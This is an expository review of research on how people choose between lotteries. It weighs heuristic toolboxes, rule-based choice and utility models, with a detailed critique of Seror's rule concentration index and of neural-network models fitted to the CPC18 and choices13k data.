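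Even with the penalty, the evidence can favour a toolbox when people mix rules. In a simulation that allowed for errors, Scheibehenne and colleagues found that 80 choices made with rule A favoured A alone over the toolbox by 40 to 1. When the simulated person used B for 16 of the choices, the evidence favoured the toolbox by 19 to 1. But when the person used only A and chose at random half the time, the evidence for A alone fell to 4 to 1, so frequent errors make it harder to tell how many rules someone uses.

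They then applied the method to an experiment in which 40 people judged which of two options was better from six clues. Feedback rewarded half of them for weighing all the clues and the other half for going by the most important clue that differed between the options. In the first group, the weighing rule alone described 14 of 20 people better than a toolbox of both rules. In the second, the toolbox described 16 of 20 better than the rewarded rule alone. Adding a third rule, which counted the clues in favour of each option, made the model worse for most people.

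These questions had right answers, so the results are weak evidence about how people choose between lotteries. The penalty also depends on what researchers assume beforehand about the mix of rules. In one simulated example, the evidence for the toolbox became 3 to 1 evidence against it when the researchers started by assuming that people would mostly use the rule that turned out to be rare.

### Which rules choices reveal

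Mohnert and colleagues estimated a separate toolbox for each of Glöckner and Pachur's 64 participants. They started with eleven strategies, including the priority heuristic, the worst-outcome and best-outcome rules, and choosing the higher expected value. They also proposed an account of how people select a strategy for each problem. The value of using strategy h on problem i is

value = (expected payoff of the lottery that h picks) − δ × (number of mental steps that h needs),

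where δ is how much the person dislikes effort. They use the strategy with the highest value.

Between L1 and L2, the expected-value strategy selects L2, which has an expected payoff of $7.20, and the worst-outcome rule selects L1, which has an expected payoff of $5. Suppose the expected-value strategy takes 10 steps and the worst-outcome rule takes 4. If each step costs 20 cents, the expected-value strategy is worth $5.20 and the worst-outcome rule $4.20, so the person chooses L2. If each step costs 50 cents, the expected-value strategy is worth $2.20 and the worst-outcome rule $3.00, so the person chooses L1.

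The table shows how often each model predicted choices that had played no part in fitting it.

| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Priority heuristic for everyone | 53.8% |
| Worst-outcome rule for everyone | 61.3% |
| Expected value for everyone | 65.8% |
| One strategy per person | 69.4% |
| Personal toolbox, fixed weights | 66.2% |
| Personal toolbox, payoff against effort | 73.3% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 76.9% |

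Letting the problem determine the strategy improved predictions by about 7 percentage points over fixed weights, which gives some support to a gate like the one in Seror's model. However, the strategy-selection model assumes that people know the expected payoff of each strategy's choice before they decide whether to work out that choice. Mohnert and colleagues also tried a version in which people learn from experience which strategies suit which problems. It predicted 68.6% of choices, slightly fewer than a model that gives each person a single strategy.

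The low score for fixed weights is weak evidence against random rules. When a model draws a rule at random, its expected score is the weighted average of its rules' scores, so it can't exceed the score of its best rule on the same choices. Even a model that predicts every choice frequency exactly could score poorly. For example, if someone picks L1 70% of the time, always predicting L1 is right 70% of the time, while predicting at random with the correct 70–30 split is right only 58% of the time.

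The average estimated toolbox contained 4.3 strategies. About 80% of toolboxes included expected value and 71% included the worst-outcome rule. Because expected value is the simplest utility model, its success makes it hard to draw a strict contrast between heuristics and utility models. That success also suggests that Seror's rule library, which omits expected value, lacks a rule that would explain many choices.

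The lotteries that people chose had an average expected value of 130.8. The toolbox with strategy selection predicted 143.4 and so overestimated how well people chose, while prospect theory predicted 113.1 and underestimated it.

Later work has used such models to compare groups. Bolenz and Pachur (2024) conclude that older adults select different strategies from younger adults, but not simpler ones.

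### Mixtures of utility types

Economists have used similar statistical methods to estimate the shares of choices or people that different utility theories describe. Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström (2009) attributed about 55% of lottery choices to expected utility and 45% to prospect theory. Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper (2010) classified about 80% of people as distorting probabilities as prospect theory describes, and about 20% as close to maximising expected value. Anna Conte, John Hey and Peter Moffatt (2011) found a split of about 80% for rank-dependent utility and 20% for expected utility.

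A mixture can describe differences between people or switching by one person. Let π(k) be the share of type k and f(k,t) the probability that type k makes the choice observed in question t. If each person has one type, the probability of all their choices is

Σ π(k) × [f(k,1) × f(k,2) × f(k,3) × …],

where the sum runs over the types. If they draw a new type for every question, the probability is instead

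[Σ π(k) f(k,1)] × [Σ π(k) f(k,2)] × [Σ π(k) f(k,3)] × …

Suppose one type always takes L1, the other always takes L2, and each has a share of one half. Under the first formula, half of all people choose L1 four times out of four. Under the second, only one person in sixteen does. Bruhin et al. and Conte et al. assign types to people, so their shares are fractions of the population. Harrison and Rutström's shares apply to choices, so one person can use both theories.

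The researchers included only utility theories in their statistical analysis, so these shares don't measure how many people use heuristics. Someone who always uses the worst-outcome rule would still be counted under one of those theories.

### Letting people choose by rule

Halevy and Mayraz (2022), in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, let people write down a rule if they wished. Their 324 participants, online workers in the United States and students in Melbourne, divided a budget among shares in two, three or six imaginary companies. Only one company, chosen at random with equal odds, would pay out on its shares, so each way of dividing the budget was a lottery. Buying only the cheapest shares gave the highest expected payoff, and buying equal numbers of every share gave the highest minimum payoff.

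Participants divided the budget themselves in ten problems. For another ten, they designed a single rule, which the computer applied to all ten. The rule could set how many companies to invest in, whether to buy equal numbers of shares or spend equal amounts of money, and whether to buy a minimum number of shares in every company first. Participants then chose between the two methods for a final ten problems, and 67% chose a rule.

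Someone with a clear preference over lotteries would usually do better to decide case by case, because the rules allowed only some of the possible portfolios. People may instead have chosen rules for convenience, since designing a rule took about a minute and deciding case by case took two to three. Halevy and Mayraz tested this explanation in several ways. The share of participants choosing a rule did not depend on whether they could reuse their earlier rule or had to design a new one, or on whether the stakes were lower among the students. With six companies, choosing case by case took longer, and only 50% of people made choices that a utility function could explain, compared with 78% with two companies. Yet the share choosing a rule was similar, at 70% with six companies and 68% with two.

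These checks make it unlikely that laziness explains most of the result. But the preference for rules was much stronger among the online workers (79%) than the students (49%), and Halevy and Mayraz can only guess why. Confidence in using the rule-design screen was the strongest predictor of choosing a rule, so the 67% partly reflects how easy people found the software.

Halevy and Mayraz report that 72% of the rules people chose for the last ten problems matched no simple utility function. That figure seems too high because it appears to include the 17.5% who bought equal numbers of shares in every company, as an infinitely risk-averse person would. Leaving them out lowers it to about 55%.

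People who write a rule when invited to may choose differently without the invitation. Halevy and Mayraz therefore compared people's final portfolios with the ones they had earlier chosen case by case, using an index that equals 1 when a single utility function could explain all of a person's choices. Among participants who could design a new rule, adding the final portfolios to the earlier ones lowered the index by an average of 0.011 for those who used a rule and 0.022 for those who decided case by case. The rules therefore fitted people's earlier choices fairly well, although the drop could be smaller for rule users because a computer applies a rule without error.

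The experiment is good evidence that many people are willing to commit to a simple rule. It is much weaker evidence for random rule models, because the people who chose a rule applied the same one to all ten problems.

### Describing a rule to someone else

Arrieta and Nielsen (2024), in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, used a different test of whether people follow a rule. Their participants chose between lotteries in one experiment and between charities in another, and described in a message how they had decided. Other people, the "replicators", read the messages and tried to reproduce the choices. Choices are easy to reproduce from a message such as "I take the lottery with the highest worst payment", but not from "I go with my gut".

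Arrieta and Nielsen varied the complexity of the options. They gave the replicators of both groups the same menus, because choices from simple menus might have been easier to guess whatever the message said. They found that people use different processes for complex and simple decisions, and that the processes used for complex options are easier to describe. This supports Simon's view that people simplify when calculation becomes difficult.

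This is compatible with Halevy and Mayraz's finding that people were no keener on rules when there were more companies, because the two experiments measured different things. A person can prefer to design a rule in both simple and complex problems, and still follow a more easily described procedure in the complex ones.

A successful replication is better evidence than a description alone because it shows that the description agrees with the choices, but the person might not have used the same procedure if nobody had asked for a description. A procedure can also be easy to describe without being a crude heuristic. For example, "I take the higher average payment" describes a person who maximises expected value.

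### What people look at

Even a model that fits someone's choices perfectly can't establish how they decided. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a procedure that finds the feature on which two options differ most and takes the option that is better on it. This procedure doesn't require calculating a value for either option.

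Suppose a person measures differences as ratios. L2's prize is 12/5, or 2.4, times L1's, while L1's chance of paying its prize is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times L2's. The prizes differ more, so the person takes L2. The inequality 12/5 > 1/0.6 is equivalent to 0.6 × 12 > 1 × 5, which means that L2 has the higher expected value. For any two lotteries that each pay one prize or nothing, this person makes the same choices as someone who calculates expected values.

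Records of where people look can help to show whether they compare ratios or calculate expected values. Someone who compares ratios would look from one prize to the other, while someone who calculates expected values would look from each prize to its own probability. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, who included all three inventors of the priority heuristic, recorded which amounts and probabilities people looked up and in what order (*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, 2013). In their first experiment, the heuristic predicted the direction of search better than a model in which people evaluate each lottery separately. But neither model correctly predicted how often people looked at each item, which depended mainly on how similar the lotteries were on each feature, as in Rubinstein's procedure.

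However, people may look at information without using it. Brandstätter and colleagues assume that people read all the information before they apply the heuristic, so someone who looks at every number may still decide based only on the worst outcomes. Search records are stronger evidence against rules that require information a person never looked at.

In a second experiment, Pachur and colleagues found that people relied more on the priority heuristic when problems were difficult and traded off amounts against probabilities more when they were easy. This agrees with the inventors' restriction of the heuristic to difficult problems and also supports the idea of a toolbox.

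People can trade off payoffs and probabilities without multiplying them. Pachur and colleagues cite a study by Edward Cokely and Colleen Kelley, who asked people to report their thoughts while choosing. People whose choices matched expected value had rarely calculated it. They were more likely to make remarks such as "$900 is a lot more than $125" or "30% just won't happen". Some of the people whose toolboxes seem to contain the expected-value strategy may therefore be using simple comparisons that happen to favor the same lottery.

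## Do fitted utility models reproduce the rule-like patterns in repeated choices?

A rule and a utility function can lead to the same choices, so Seror's *How Many Mechanisms?* (May 2026 version) compares them statistically. Seror finds the smallest number of simple rules that can account for a person's choices, fits a utility model to the same person, and checks whether choices simulated from that model can be covered by equally few rules. If people maximised utility with some noise, their real choices should need about as many rules as the simulated ones.

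### The rule concentration index

Seror's measure is the Maximum Rule Concentration Index, or rule concentration index for short. To compute it, a researcher assigns every observed choice to one rule in the library. The rule must be active, so it has to recommend the lottery the person actually chose. If s(f) is the share of choices assigned to rule f, the concentration of the assignment is

Σ s(f)²,

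the same sum of squares that economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the highest concentration that any permitted assignment can reach. It equals 1 if a single rule recommends every choice the person made, and one divided by the index gives an "effective number of rules".

A toy example in the January 2026 version pools seven choices from four well-known patterns in risky choice. The salience rule accounts for six of them, and the seventh requires another rule. The index is therefore (6/7)² + (1/7)² = 37/49, or about 0.76, and the effective number of rules is 1.3.

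An index of 0.5 or so means very little, because the attention rules guarantee it. If a person chooses the left lottery with frequency α, a researcher can always assign those choices to "always left" and the others to "always right". The index can therefore never be lower than

α² + (1 − α)².

Seror calls this the mechanical floor and focuses on the excess above it. In the toy example, if four of the seven choices were on the left, the floor would be 25/49, or 0.51.

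In a longer example, someone chooses ten times between L1 (5 dollars for sure) and L2 (a 60% chance of 12 dollars), and ten times between L1 and L3 (a 10% chance of 20 dollars, otherwise 2), with L1 on the left. The paper's eight rules cover the choices as follows.

| Choice | Times made | Active rules |
|---|---|---|
| L1 over L2 | 7 | Worst outcome, salience, disappointment, always left |
| L2 over L1 | 3 | Best outcome, modal outcome, regret, always right |
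| L1 over L3 | 2 | Worst outcome, modal outcome, always left |
| L3 over L1 | 8 | Best outcome, salience, regret, always right |

Salience covers 15 of the 20 choices, more than any other rule, and the modal-outcome rule covers the other 5. The index is therefore 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The person chose left 9 times out of 20, so the floor is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 and the excess is 0.12. Without salience in the library, the best split would be 11 to 9, and the excess would be zero.

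### The CPC18 experiment

Seror's main data come from CPC18, a 2018 choice prediction competition in which teams of researchers submitted models to predict how people would choose in new problems. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues describe the experiments behind it in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019). Participants, mostly undergraduates at two Israeli universities, each faced 30 problems in random order and made 25 consecutive choices on each one. They saw no results for the first five trials. From the sixth trial on, they saw what both lotteries had paid after each choice. One randomly selected choice counted for payment.

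Seror analyses 686 of the 926 people in the full data set. Excluding problems that hid the probabilities of one option leaves 20 to 28 problems per person. Seror uses the 20 trials with feedback from each problem, so each person contributes 400 to 560 choices.

In some problems, the payoffs of the two lotteries were correlated. Seror's salience and regret rules treat the lotteries as independent, so in those problems the rules may not match the comparison participants faced.

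Seror fits a utility model with logit noise to each person's choices, which gives a choice probability for each problem. Seror then simulates 500 data sets for that person on the same problems, drawing each choice independently with those probabilities, and computes the index for each data set. If very few of the simulated data sets have an index as high as the real one, the test rejects the model for that person. Seror runs this test for expected value, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory.

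### BEAST

The fourth model in the comparison, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), comes from psychology. Ido Erev and colleagues published it in 2017. Plonsky and colleagues describe it as combining sensitivity to expected value with a mental sampling process that may be biased. In the model, a person values each lottery at its estimated expected value, plus the average of a few imagined results, plus random error.

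The imagined results come from one of four "tools". The first draws from the lottery using its actual probabilities, the second treats all the listed amounts as equally likely, the third uses only whether a result is a gain or a loss, and the fourth tends to produce the worst outcome.

A person who imagines one result per lottery and makes no random error values L1 at 5 + 5 = 10. They value L2 at 7.2 + 12 = 19.2 if they imagine winning, and at 7.2 if they imagine losing. So they choose L2 60% of the time with the fair tool, half the time with the equal-chances tool, and never with the pessimistic tool.

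BEAST is a stronger rival than prospect theory for data of this kind. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), no prospect theory model reached the top ten in CPC15, the competition's predecessor, and the winner was a small extension of BEAST. But BEAST is an unusual utility model because it assumes that people pick one of four sampling tools at random. This is similar to picking one of several rules at random, so evidence against BEAST is not necessarily evidence for random rules.

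### The excess and the rejections

The index averages 0.545 across the 686 people and the floor averages 0.517, so the average excess is 0.028 (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.031). About 72% of people have a positive excess, 24% have an excess above 0.05, and nobody's choices fit a single rule.

An excess of 0.028 is small. Two rules that split the choices 59 to 41 have a concentration of 0.517, and a 65 to 35 split has a concentration of 0.545. So for a typical person, replacing the attention rules with the best available set changes the concentration about as much as moving 6 choices in every 100 to the leading rule.

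The excess is small but larger than the fitted models predict. The table shows the share of people for whom the test rejects each model at two significance levels. The first row uses no model of preferences, only a shuffle of each person's choices across all trials.

| Model | Rejected at 5% | Rejected at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled choices | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| Expected value | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Expected utility | 64.4% | 57.0% |
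| Cumulative prospect theory | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| BEAST | 52.9% | 44.8% |

If prospect theory were true of everyone, a test at the 5% level should reject it for about 5% of people. When Seror simulated people who followed the theory, the test rejected it for only 2.9% of them, so sampling error can't explain a rejection rate of 61.5%.

Estimates at the edge of the allowed range are not the main reason that the test rejected prospect theory. About 38% of people had estimates at the edge of the range that Seror allowed for the curvature of the value function, where it becomes a straight line, and the fitted model might have been a bad one for them. But the test still rejected prospect theory at the 1% level for 50.5% of the people whose estimates for curvature and probability weighting were both well inside the range.

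### How many rules the excess needs

Seror tests smaller libraries by selecting rules on half the people and trying them on the rest. Another version of the test splits the problems instead. Each library keeps the attention rules and adds a limited number of the other six. The table shows how much of the excess remains.

| Places | Usual best set when splitting people | Excess kept, new people | Excess kept, new problems |
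|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salience | 40% | 26% |
| 2 | Salience, modal outcome | 71% | 63% |
| 3 | Salience, modal outcome, regret | 82% | 75% |
| 4 | Salience, modal outcome, regret, best outcome | 90% | 90% |

The modal-outcome rule stays in the set in both versions, but the places of salience and regret are less certain. When Seror selects four rules using one half of the problems, the modal-outcome, worst-outcome and best-outcome rules appear most often. So the claim that four rules are nearly enough looks solid, but whether salience ranks first depends partly on which problems people faced. Seror also points out that ninety percent of the excess is only about 0.025 on a scale that runs to 1.

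Seror doesn't claim that people use the winning rules. The index selects the most concentrated assignment, which can be wrong even for someone who does choose by rules. Suppose the person in the example above draws the salience rule 70% of the time, the modal-outcome rule 20% and the best-outcome rule 10%. They would take L1 over L2 70% of the time and L3 over L1 80% of the time, as in the table. The index assigns 75% of those choices to salience, 25% to the modal outcome and none to the best outcome.

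### What the test rejects

The index depends only on how many times a person chose each lottery in each problem. Two models that give the same choice probabilities will therefore produce the same distributions of simulated counts and of the index, even if they assume different mental processes.

A random utility model can match the example exactly. The person might rank the lotteries L3, L1, L2 on 50% of occasions, L3, L2, L1 on 30% and L1, L2, L3 on 20%. They would then choose L1 over L2 70% of the time and L3 over L1 80% of the time without using any rules. Matching the counts is even easier for CPC18 as a whole. When each problem has its own two lotteries, some distribution over rankings fits any set of choice frequencies, so the index could never provide evidence against a random utility model.

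A model that matched a person's choice frequencies exactly would usually pass easily. The index is a sum of squares, so it is higher when the counts are more lopsided. Simulated choices vary randomly around their probabilities, which raises the index on average. The artificial data sets would therefore have an average index at least as high as that of the real data.

The rejections therefore apply to models that give each person one fixed utility function with a few parameters and add independent noise, not to utility in general. These models don't allow the preferences themselves to vary. Each model has to match 20 to 28 choice frequencies at once, and with 20 choices behind each frequency, even modest misses add up to a clear rejection.

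Seror would reply that the real choices could have been more or less concentrated than the simulated ones, and they turned out to be more concentrated. This supports rules less than it seems to, because almost any poor fit will tend to leave the real index above the simulated one. A person's choice frequencies may differ from the fitted ones for reasons unrelated to any rule in the library, perhaps because they like some amounts and dislike others. These differences make the counts more lopsided in some problems and less lopsided in others, but because the index uses squares, the increases outweigh the decreases on average.

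The shuffling test has the same weakness. It mixes choices from different problems, so the shuffled frequencies all move towards the person's overall share of left choices. Anyone who chooses fairly consistently within each problem, for whatever reason, will have choices that look more concentrated than the shuffled ones. A more informative test would keep each problem's 20 choices together and shuffle which problem they belong to. If the real index still stood out from the shuffled values, the rules would have to reflect something about the lotteries themselves.

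Two further features of the test make the rejections hard to interpret. The first shows up when Seror sorts people into quarters by their excess.

| Quarter | Mean excess | Prospect theory rejected at 5% | BEAST rejected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest excess | 0.090 | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Second | 0.028 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| Third | 0.004 | 28.7% | 29.2% |
| Lowest excess | −0.010 | 50.3% | 39.2% |

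For people in the lowest quarter, no set of rules does better than "always left" and "always right", yet the test rejects prospect theory for half of them. Seror attributes these rejections to a pattern in their left and right choices that the models don't generate. Because the test compares the whole index, including the floor, it can reject a model for someone who picks the left lottery more often than the model predicts, even if that person shows no sign of using the other rules. Comparing only the excess over the floor would remove most of this problem.

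The excess should never be negative, since the attention rules always reach the floor. Negative values arise because finding the exact best assignment takes too long for hundreds of choices, so Seror uses a faster search that sometimes misses it. Setting every negative value to zero would raise the mean excess only slightly, from 0.028 to about 0.031.

The other difficulty is that Seror fits prospect theory to each person but simulates BEAST with one published set of values for everybody. For each problem, the simulation averages the choices of 1,500 BEAST agents into one probability and draws every artificial participant's choices from it. But BEAST's agents differ from one another. If half of them nearly always took L1 and half nearly always took L2, every artificial participant would have a 50% chance of choosing either lottery on each trial, unlike any of BEAST's own agents. Real people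 who had settled on one lottery would then make far more concentrated choices than the artificial participants, even if BEAST described each of them well. The average also includes the five trials without feedback, which the real data leave out. Keeping each simulated agent's choices together would be a fairer test, and the rejection rate might be much lower.

### Learning from feedback

Repeated choices in CPC18 are also unusual because people learn something new between repetitions. Suppose someone is choosing between L1 and L3. There is a 59% chance that L3 pays only 2 dollars on all of the first five trials with feedback, and a person who sees this may well switch to L1's certain 5 dollars and keep choosing it. Another person with the same preferences might see L3 pay 20 dollars on the first of those trials and keep choosing L3.

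The index doesn't depend on the order of the choices, but learning affects it by changing the counts. If the fitted model gives a problem a probability of one half, a simulated person will choose the same lottery 18 or more times out of 20 only about once in 2,500 attempts. Someone who learns, or who gets into the habit of pressing one button, could easily do so. Prospect theory with independent noise can't reproduce such consistent choices unless its utilities strongly favour the same lottery. Some of the rejections may therefore reflect learning or habit, and the five trials before feedback are too few to show how many.

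In CPC18, the repetitions of each problem also came one after another. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, people often varied their answers on purpose when the repetition was this obvious. Deliberate variation would make the counts less lopsided than independent choices would, while habit would make them more lopsided, and nobody knows which effect is larger in CPC18.

Seror offers a further test in response to the concern about dependence between trials. Each artificial data set now draws the person's problems afresh with replacement, so some problems appear two or three times and others not at all. The share of people for whom the test rejects prospect theory falls from 61.5% to 22.7% at the 5% level, and from 52.9% to 10.9% at the 1% level.

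This version doesn't model learning, however, because the computer still draws every choice within a problem independently from one fixed probability. It adds uncertainty about which problems the person happened to face, which is large with only about 25 problems. It is probably also too severe a test. Drawing 25 problems from 25 with replacement leaves about 16 different ones, and a few rules can cover a less varied set more easily, so the simulated index tends to be too high. Seror treats the two figures as the ends of a range. The higher one describes the particular problems in the experiment. The lower one is closer to what a researcher would need to say that the same people would exceed prospect theory's predictions on another set of similar problems.

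### The CPC15 data

Seror repeated the analysis on CPC15, which used the same kind of repeated choice with feedback. The average index is 0.525, only 0.006 above the floor of 0.519. The test still rejects prospect theory for 52% of people at the 5% level, another sign that a rejection doesn't require much concentration on rules.

CPC15 is not a separate sample, so its result should not be read as a failure to replicate the main result. Plonsky and colleagues explain that five of CPC18's nine sets of problems, with their participants, came from CPC15. Their figures imply that 446 people took part in those five sets. Adding the 240 people in the first of the two new experiments gives 686, the number in Seror's main analysis. About two-thirds of the main sample therefore seem to be CPC15 participants.

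This makes the gap between 0.028 and 0.006 puzzling. If the 446 people had an average excess of 0.006, the other 240 would need an average of about 0.07, and nearly everyone with a high excess would have to come from the newer experiment. Seror's grouping of the CPC15 data may explain the gap better. The analysis counts 279 people with up to 1,660 choices each, but every participant made 750 choices, no more than 600 of them with feedback. Some of the 279 probably combine several people under one identification number. Combining people can hide concentration, because two people who each rely on a different rule look like one person who uses both. Until someone resolves this, the CPC15 figure is poor evidence for or against the main result.

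### One-shot choices and reference points

The third data set is independent of the other two and contains no repeated choices. It comes from *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020), which studied how people decide what counts as a gain or a loss, with payments of up to a week's salary. Each of the 139 participants made 70 different choices without feedback. The index is 0.597, the floor is 0.582 and the excess is 0.015. The test rejects prospect theory at the 5% level for 14.4% of participants, a much smaller share than in CPC18.

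The high floor shows that the attention rules need not have much to do with attention. A floor of 0.582 corresponds to choosing one side about 70% of the time. For example, cautious people who read both lotteries carefully would produce that figure if the experimenters often put the safer lottery on the same side.

Baillon and colleagues considered six possible reference points. One is the status quo, which made every prize in their experiment a gain. Another, MaxMin, is the highest amount a person can be sure of getting. On the menu of L1 and L2, the worst outcomes are 5 and 0 dollars, so the MaxMin reference point is 5 dollars. L1 then brings neither a gain nor a loss, while L2 offers a 60% chance of gaining 7 dollars and a 40% chance of losing 5. The other four are the lower of the two lotteries' best outcomes, the most likely amount on the menu, the lottery's own expected value, and the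 lottery itself, so that each possible result is compared with the others. They found that the status quo and MaxMin together accounted for more than 60% of their participants.

Seror fitted a model of this kind to each person, using whichever of the six reference points best fit that person's choices. Each lottery's value is its expected value plus a prospect theory term for gains and losses relative to the reference point. The test rejects this model for only 1.4% of people at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce.

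A utility model can reproduce the rule-like pattern if it has a suitable reference point. The model is something of a hybrid, because several of its reference points use the same simple menu features as Seror's rules, such as the better of the two worst outcomes. A lottery's value can therefore depend on the other lottery in the menu, which prospect theory with a fixed reference point doesn't allow.

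The low rejection rate is not strong evidence that the model is right, because the test has little power with 70 choices per person and six reference points to pick from. Seror's fit also disagrees with the original study about which reference points people use. In Seror's fit, the lottery itself is the most common reference point, at 26% of people, whereas Baillon and colleagues found little support for it. CPC18 would be a harder test, since a reference-point model would have to match 20 choices on each of more than 20 problems.

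## Predicting choice frequencies in new problems

Seror's tests of rule concentration evaluate each model on the same choices used to fit it. A harder test is to fit a model on one set of lottery problems and use it to predict choice frequencies in another. A model that has only fitted noise in the first set will predict poorly in the second.

### The choices13k data

This kind of test needs many problems, and until 2021 the largest data sets on risky choice had fewer than 300. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed more than 30 times as many. Seror fitted the random rule model to their data set, choices13k.

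Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, describe the design. The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each faced 20 pairs of lotteries and chose ten times from each pair, in two blocks of five. They received 75 cents plus a bonus that depended on one randomly selected trial. The experimenters dropped anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, which left 14,711 people, with a little over 20 for each pair. The data set gives only the share of choices that went to each lottery, pooled over everyone who faced the pair.

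Some problems had hidden probabilities for one lottery, and some had no feedback. Peterson's group and Seror both used the 9,831 pairs that remain after excluding these problems.

### Utility curves drawn by neural networks

Economists usually assume a formula for utility, such as a power function, and estimate one or two numbers in it. Peterson and colleagues instead let a neural network find the whole curve. In their neural expected utility model, the probability of choosing a lottery is proportional to

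exp(η × Σ p(i) u(x(i))),

where the lottery pays amount x(i) with probability p(i), u is the curve that the network finds, and η determines how closely choices follow expected utility. This is expected utility with logit noise. Neural prospect theory adds another network that distorts the probabilities. Because the curves can take almost any smooth shape, nobody can blame these models' errors on a badly chosen formula.

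The learned curves had conventional shapes. Utility flattened as amounts grew, and people overweighted low and medium probabilities, though much less than earlier applications of prospect theory had found. With enough data, the learned curves predicted better than every standard formula in the comparison.

Models with fewer constraints did better still. One network could give each lottery any value that did not depend on the other lottery. It improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. A "context-dependent" network, which let each lottery's value depend on both lotteries, brought the largest gain. It identified the more popular lottery in 84.8% of new problems, compared with 81.4% for neural expected utility and 82.3% for neural prospect theory.

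To find a simpler model that did as well, Peterson and colleagues built the "mixture of theories". It has two utility curves, one steeper for losses, and two probability curves, one of which overweights small probabilities. Networks that take both lotteries as input determine how to blend the curves for each pair. When one lottery dominates the other, the model skips the valuation and predicts the same choice frequency for every such pair.

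Despite its name, the mixture averages the theories' values instead of drawing one theory at random. Suppose it gave equal weight to a linear and a square-root utility function. L1 (5 dollars for sure) would then have a value of 3.62 and L2 (a 60% chance of 12 dollars) a value of 4.64, so with little noise the model would predict L2 almost every time. A person who drew one of the two functions with equal probability for each choice would choose each lottery half the time, because the linear function favours L2 and the square root favours L1.

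### How random rules compare

Seror fitted each model on a random 90% of the 9,831 menus and measured its mean squared error on the other 10%. The table gives averages over 50 such splits. The last column is the square root of the error, which roughly shows how far a typical prediction was from the observed frequency.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
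| Neural expected utility | 0.0222 | 14.9 |
| Neural cumulative prospect theory | 0.0215 | 14.6 |
| Neural prospect theory | 0.0206 | 14.4 |
| Any value for each lottery | 0.0192 | 13.9 |
| Context-dependent network | 0.0134 | 11.6 |
| Random rules with a gate | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
| Mixture of theories | 0.0114 | 10.7 |
| Boosted trees, summary statistics | 0.0100 | 10.0 |
| Boosted trees, statistics and rule recommendations | 0.0096 | 9.8 |

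Boosted trees are a general machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The summary statistics include each lottery's expected value and standard deviation. Seror's main text gives an error of 0.0096 for summary statistics alone, but the detailed results give that figure for summary statistics combined with the rules' recommendations.

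The random rule model predicts clearly better than every model with a fixed valuation. It predicts almost as well as the mixture of theories, and better when the two are trained on less than about 70% of the menus. The two models have very different ingredients, but in both, the way a menu is evaluated depends on its features. The test is therefore good evidence that people evaluate lotteries differently on different menus, but much weaker evidence about whether they switch among rules or among utility functions.

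Seror sums up the result by saying that random rules close about 97% of the gap between neural expected utility and the mixture of theories:

(0.0222 − 0.0117) / (0.0222 − 0.0114) ≈ 0.97.

This percentage falls to 86% if boosted trees using only summary statistics replace the mixture as the benchmark, and to 83% if the trees also use the rule recommendations.

Sampling error makes the remaining gap more important than it looks. A frequency based on 25 independent choices has an expected squared sampling error of 0.010 if the true split is even, and 0.0064 if it is 80 to 20. Seror puts the typical number of repetitions at more than 25, but one person's five choices in a block are unlikely to be independent, so the size of the sampling error is uncertain. If that error averaged 0.008, the random rule model would still have 0.0037 of avoidable error, nearly twice as much as the trees with summary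 statistics.

### Shuffled data

A model can predict well because it describes people correctly or because it is flexible enough to describe anything. To separate these explanations, Seror shuffled the choice frequencies among the training menus, which destroys any connection between the lotteries and the choices, and fitted the models again. The measure of restrictiveness is

(training error on shuffled data) / (training error of a constant prediction).

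A value of 1 means that the model did not fit the noise at all. The value was about 1.0 for the random rule model and about 0.2 for the mixture of theories.

The model's good score shows that it is small for a data set of this size, but not that its rules greatly restrict what it can fit. The gate has 143 free parameters and there are about 8,850 training menus, and almost any model with so few parameters would score well. For example, a linear regression with 143 irrelevant predictors would reduce the error on shuffled data by about 1.6%, so it would also score close to 1.

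By the same reasoning, a linear regression would need about 7,000 irrelevant predictors to score 0.2. That would be a remarkable amount of memorisation, even for a neural network, because Peterson and colleagues introduced this model as a simplification. Seror ran the mixture through a separate software library, so a technical fault could explain the result.

### What the neural utility models leave out

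The gap between random rules and neural expected utility does not measure the gap between random rules and random utility, because each neural utility model has one valuation for the whole population and adds logit noise. Random utility allows tastes to differ between participants, as they do in reality.

Even the network that can give each lottery any value satisfies simple scalability, meaning that only the utility gap determines how random a choice is. Pooled choices can violate simple scalability even when no individual's choices do, as Si's snack data illustrated. Suppose half of a group is cautious and half is bold. They will split evenly between a safe lottery and a risky one, but almost all of them will take a 70% chance of 12 dollars over a 60% chance of the same amount. A single valuation with logit noise has trouble fitting both facts. Peterson and colleagues conclude from the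 context-dependent network's success that one lottery affects the perceived value of the other, but differences in taste between people could explain part of that success.

Guessing creates a similar difficulty. If 28% of people guess, no lottery can attract more than 86% of choices. Logit noise imposes no such ceiling. The attention rules can impose one, and the mixture of theories assigns a fixed choice frequency to dominated lotteries. A fairer comparison than Seror's would include a model that combines a spread of risk attitudes with a guessing rate.

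The most general random utility model could not be included in the comparison because it makes no predictions about menus of new lotteries. When each menu contains two lotteries that appear in no other menu, the model can fit any choice frequencies.

### Transfer to laboratory choices

Seror also used the models fitted to choices13k, without adjusting them, to predict choices on the 180 CPC18 menus that stated all the probabilities. The random rule model had an error of 0.0148, the context-dependent network 0.0173 and the neural utility models about 0.032. The mixture of theories, the best of these models on choices13k, had an error of 0.0943.

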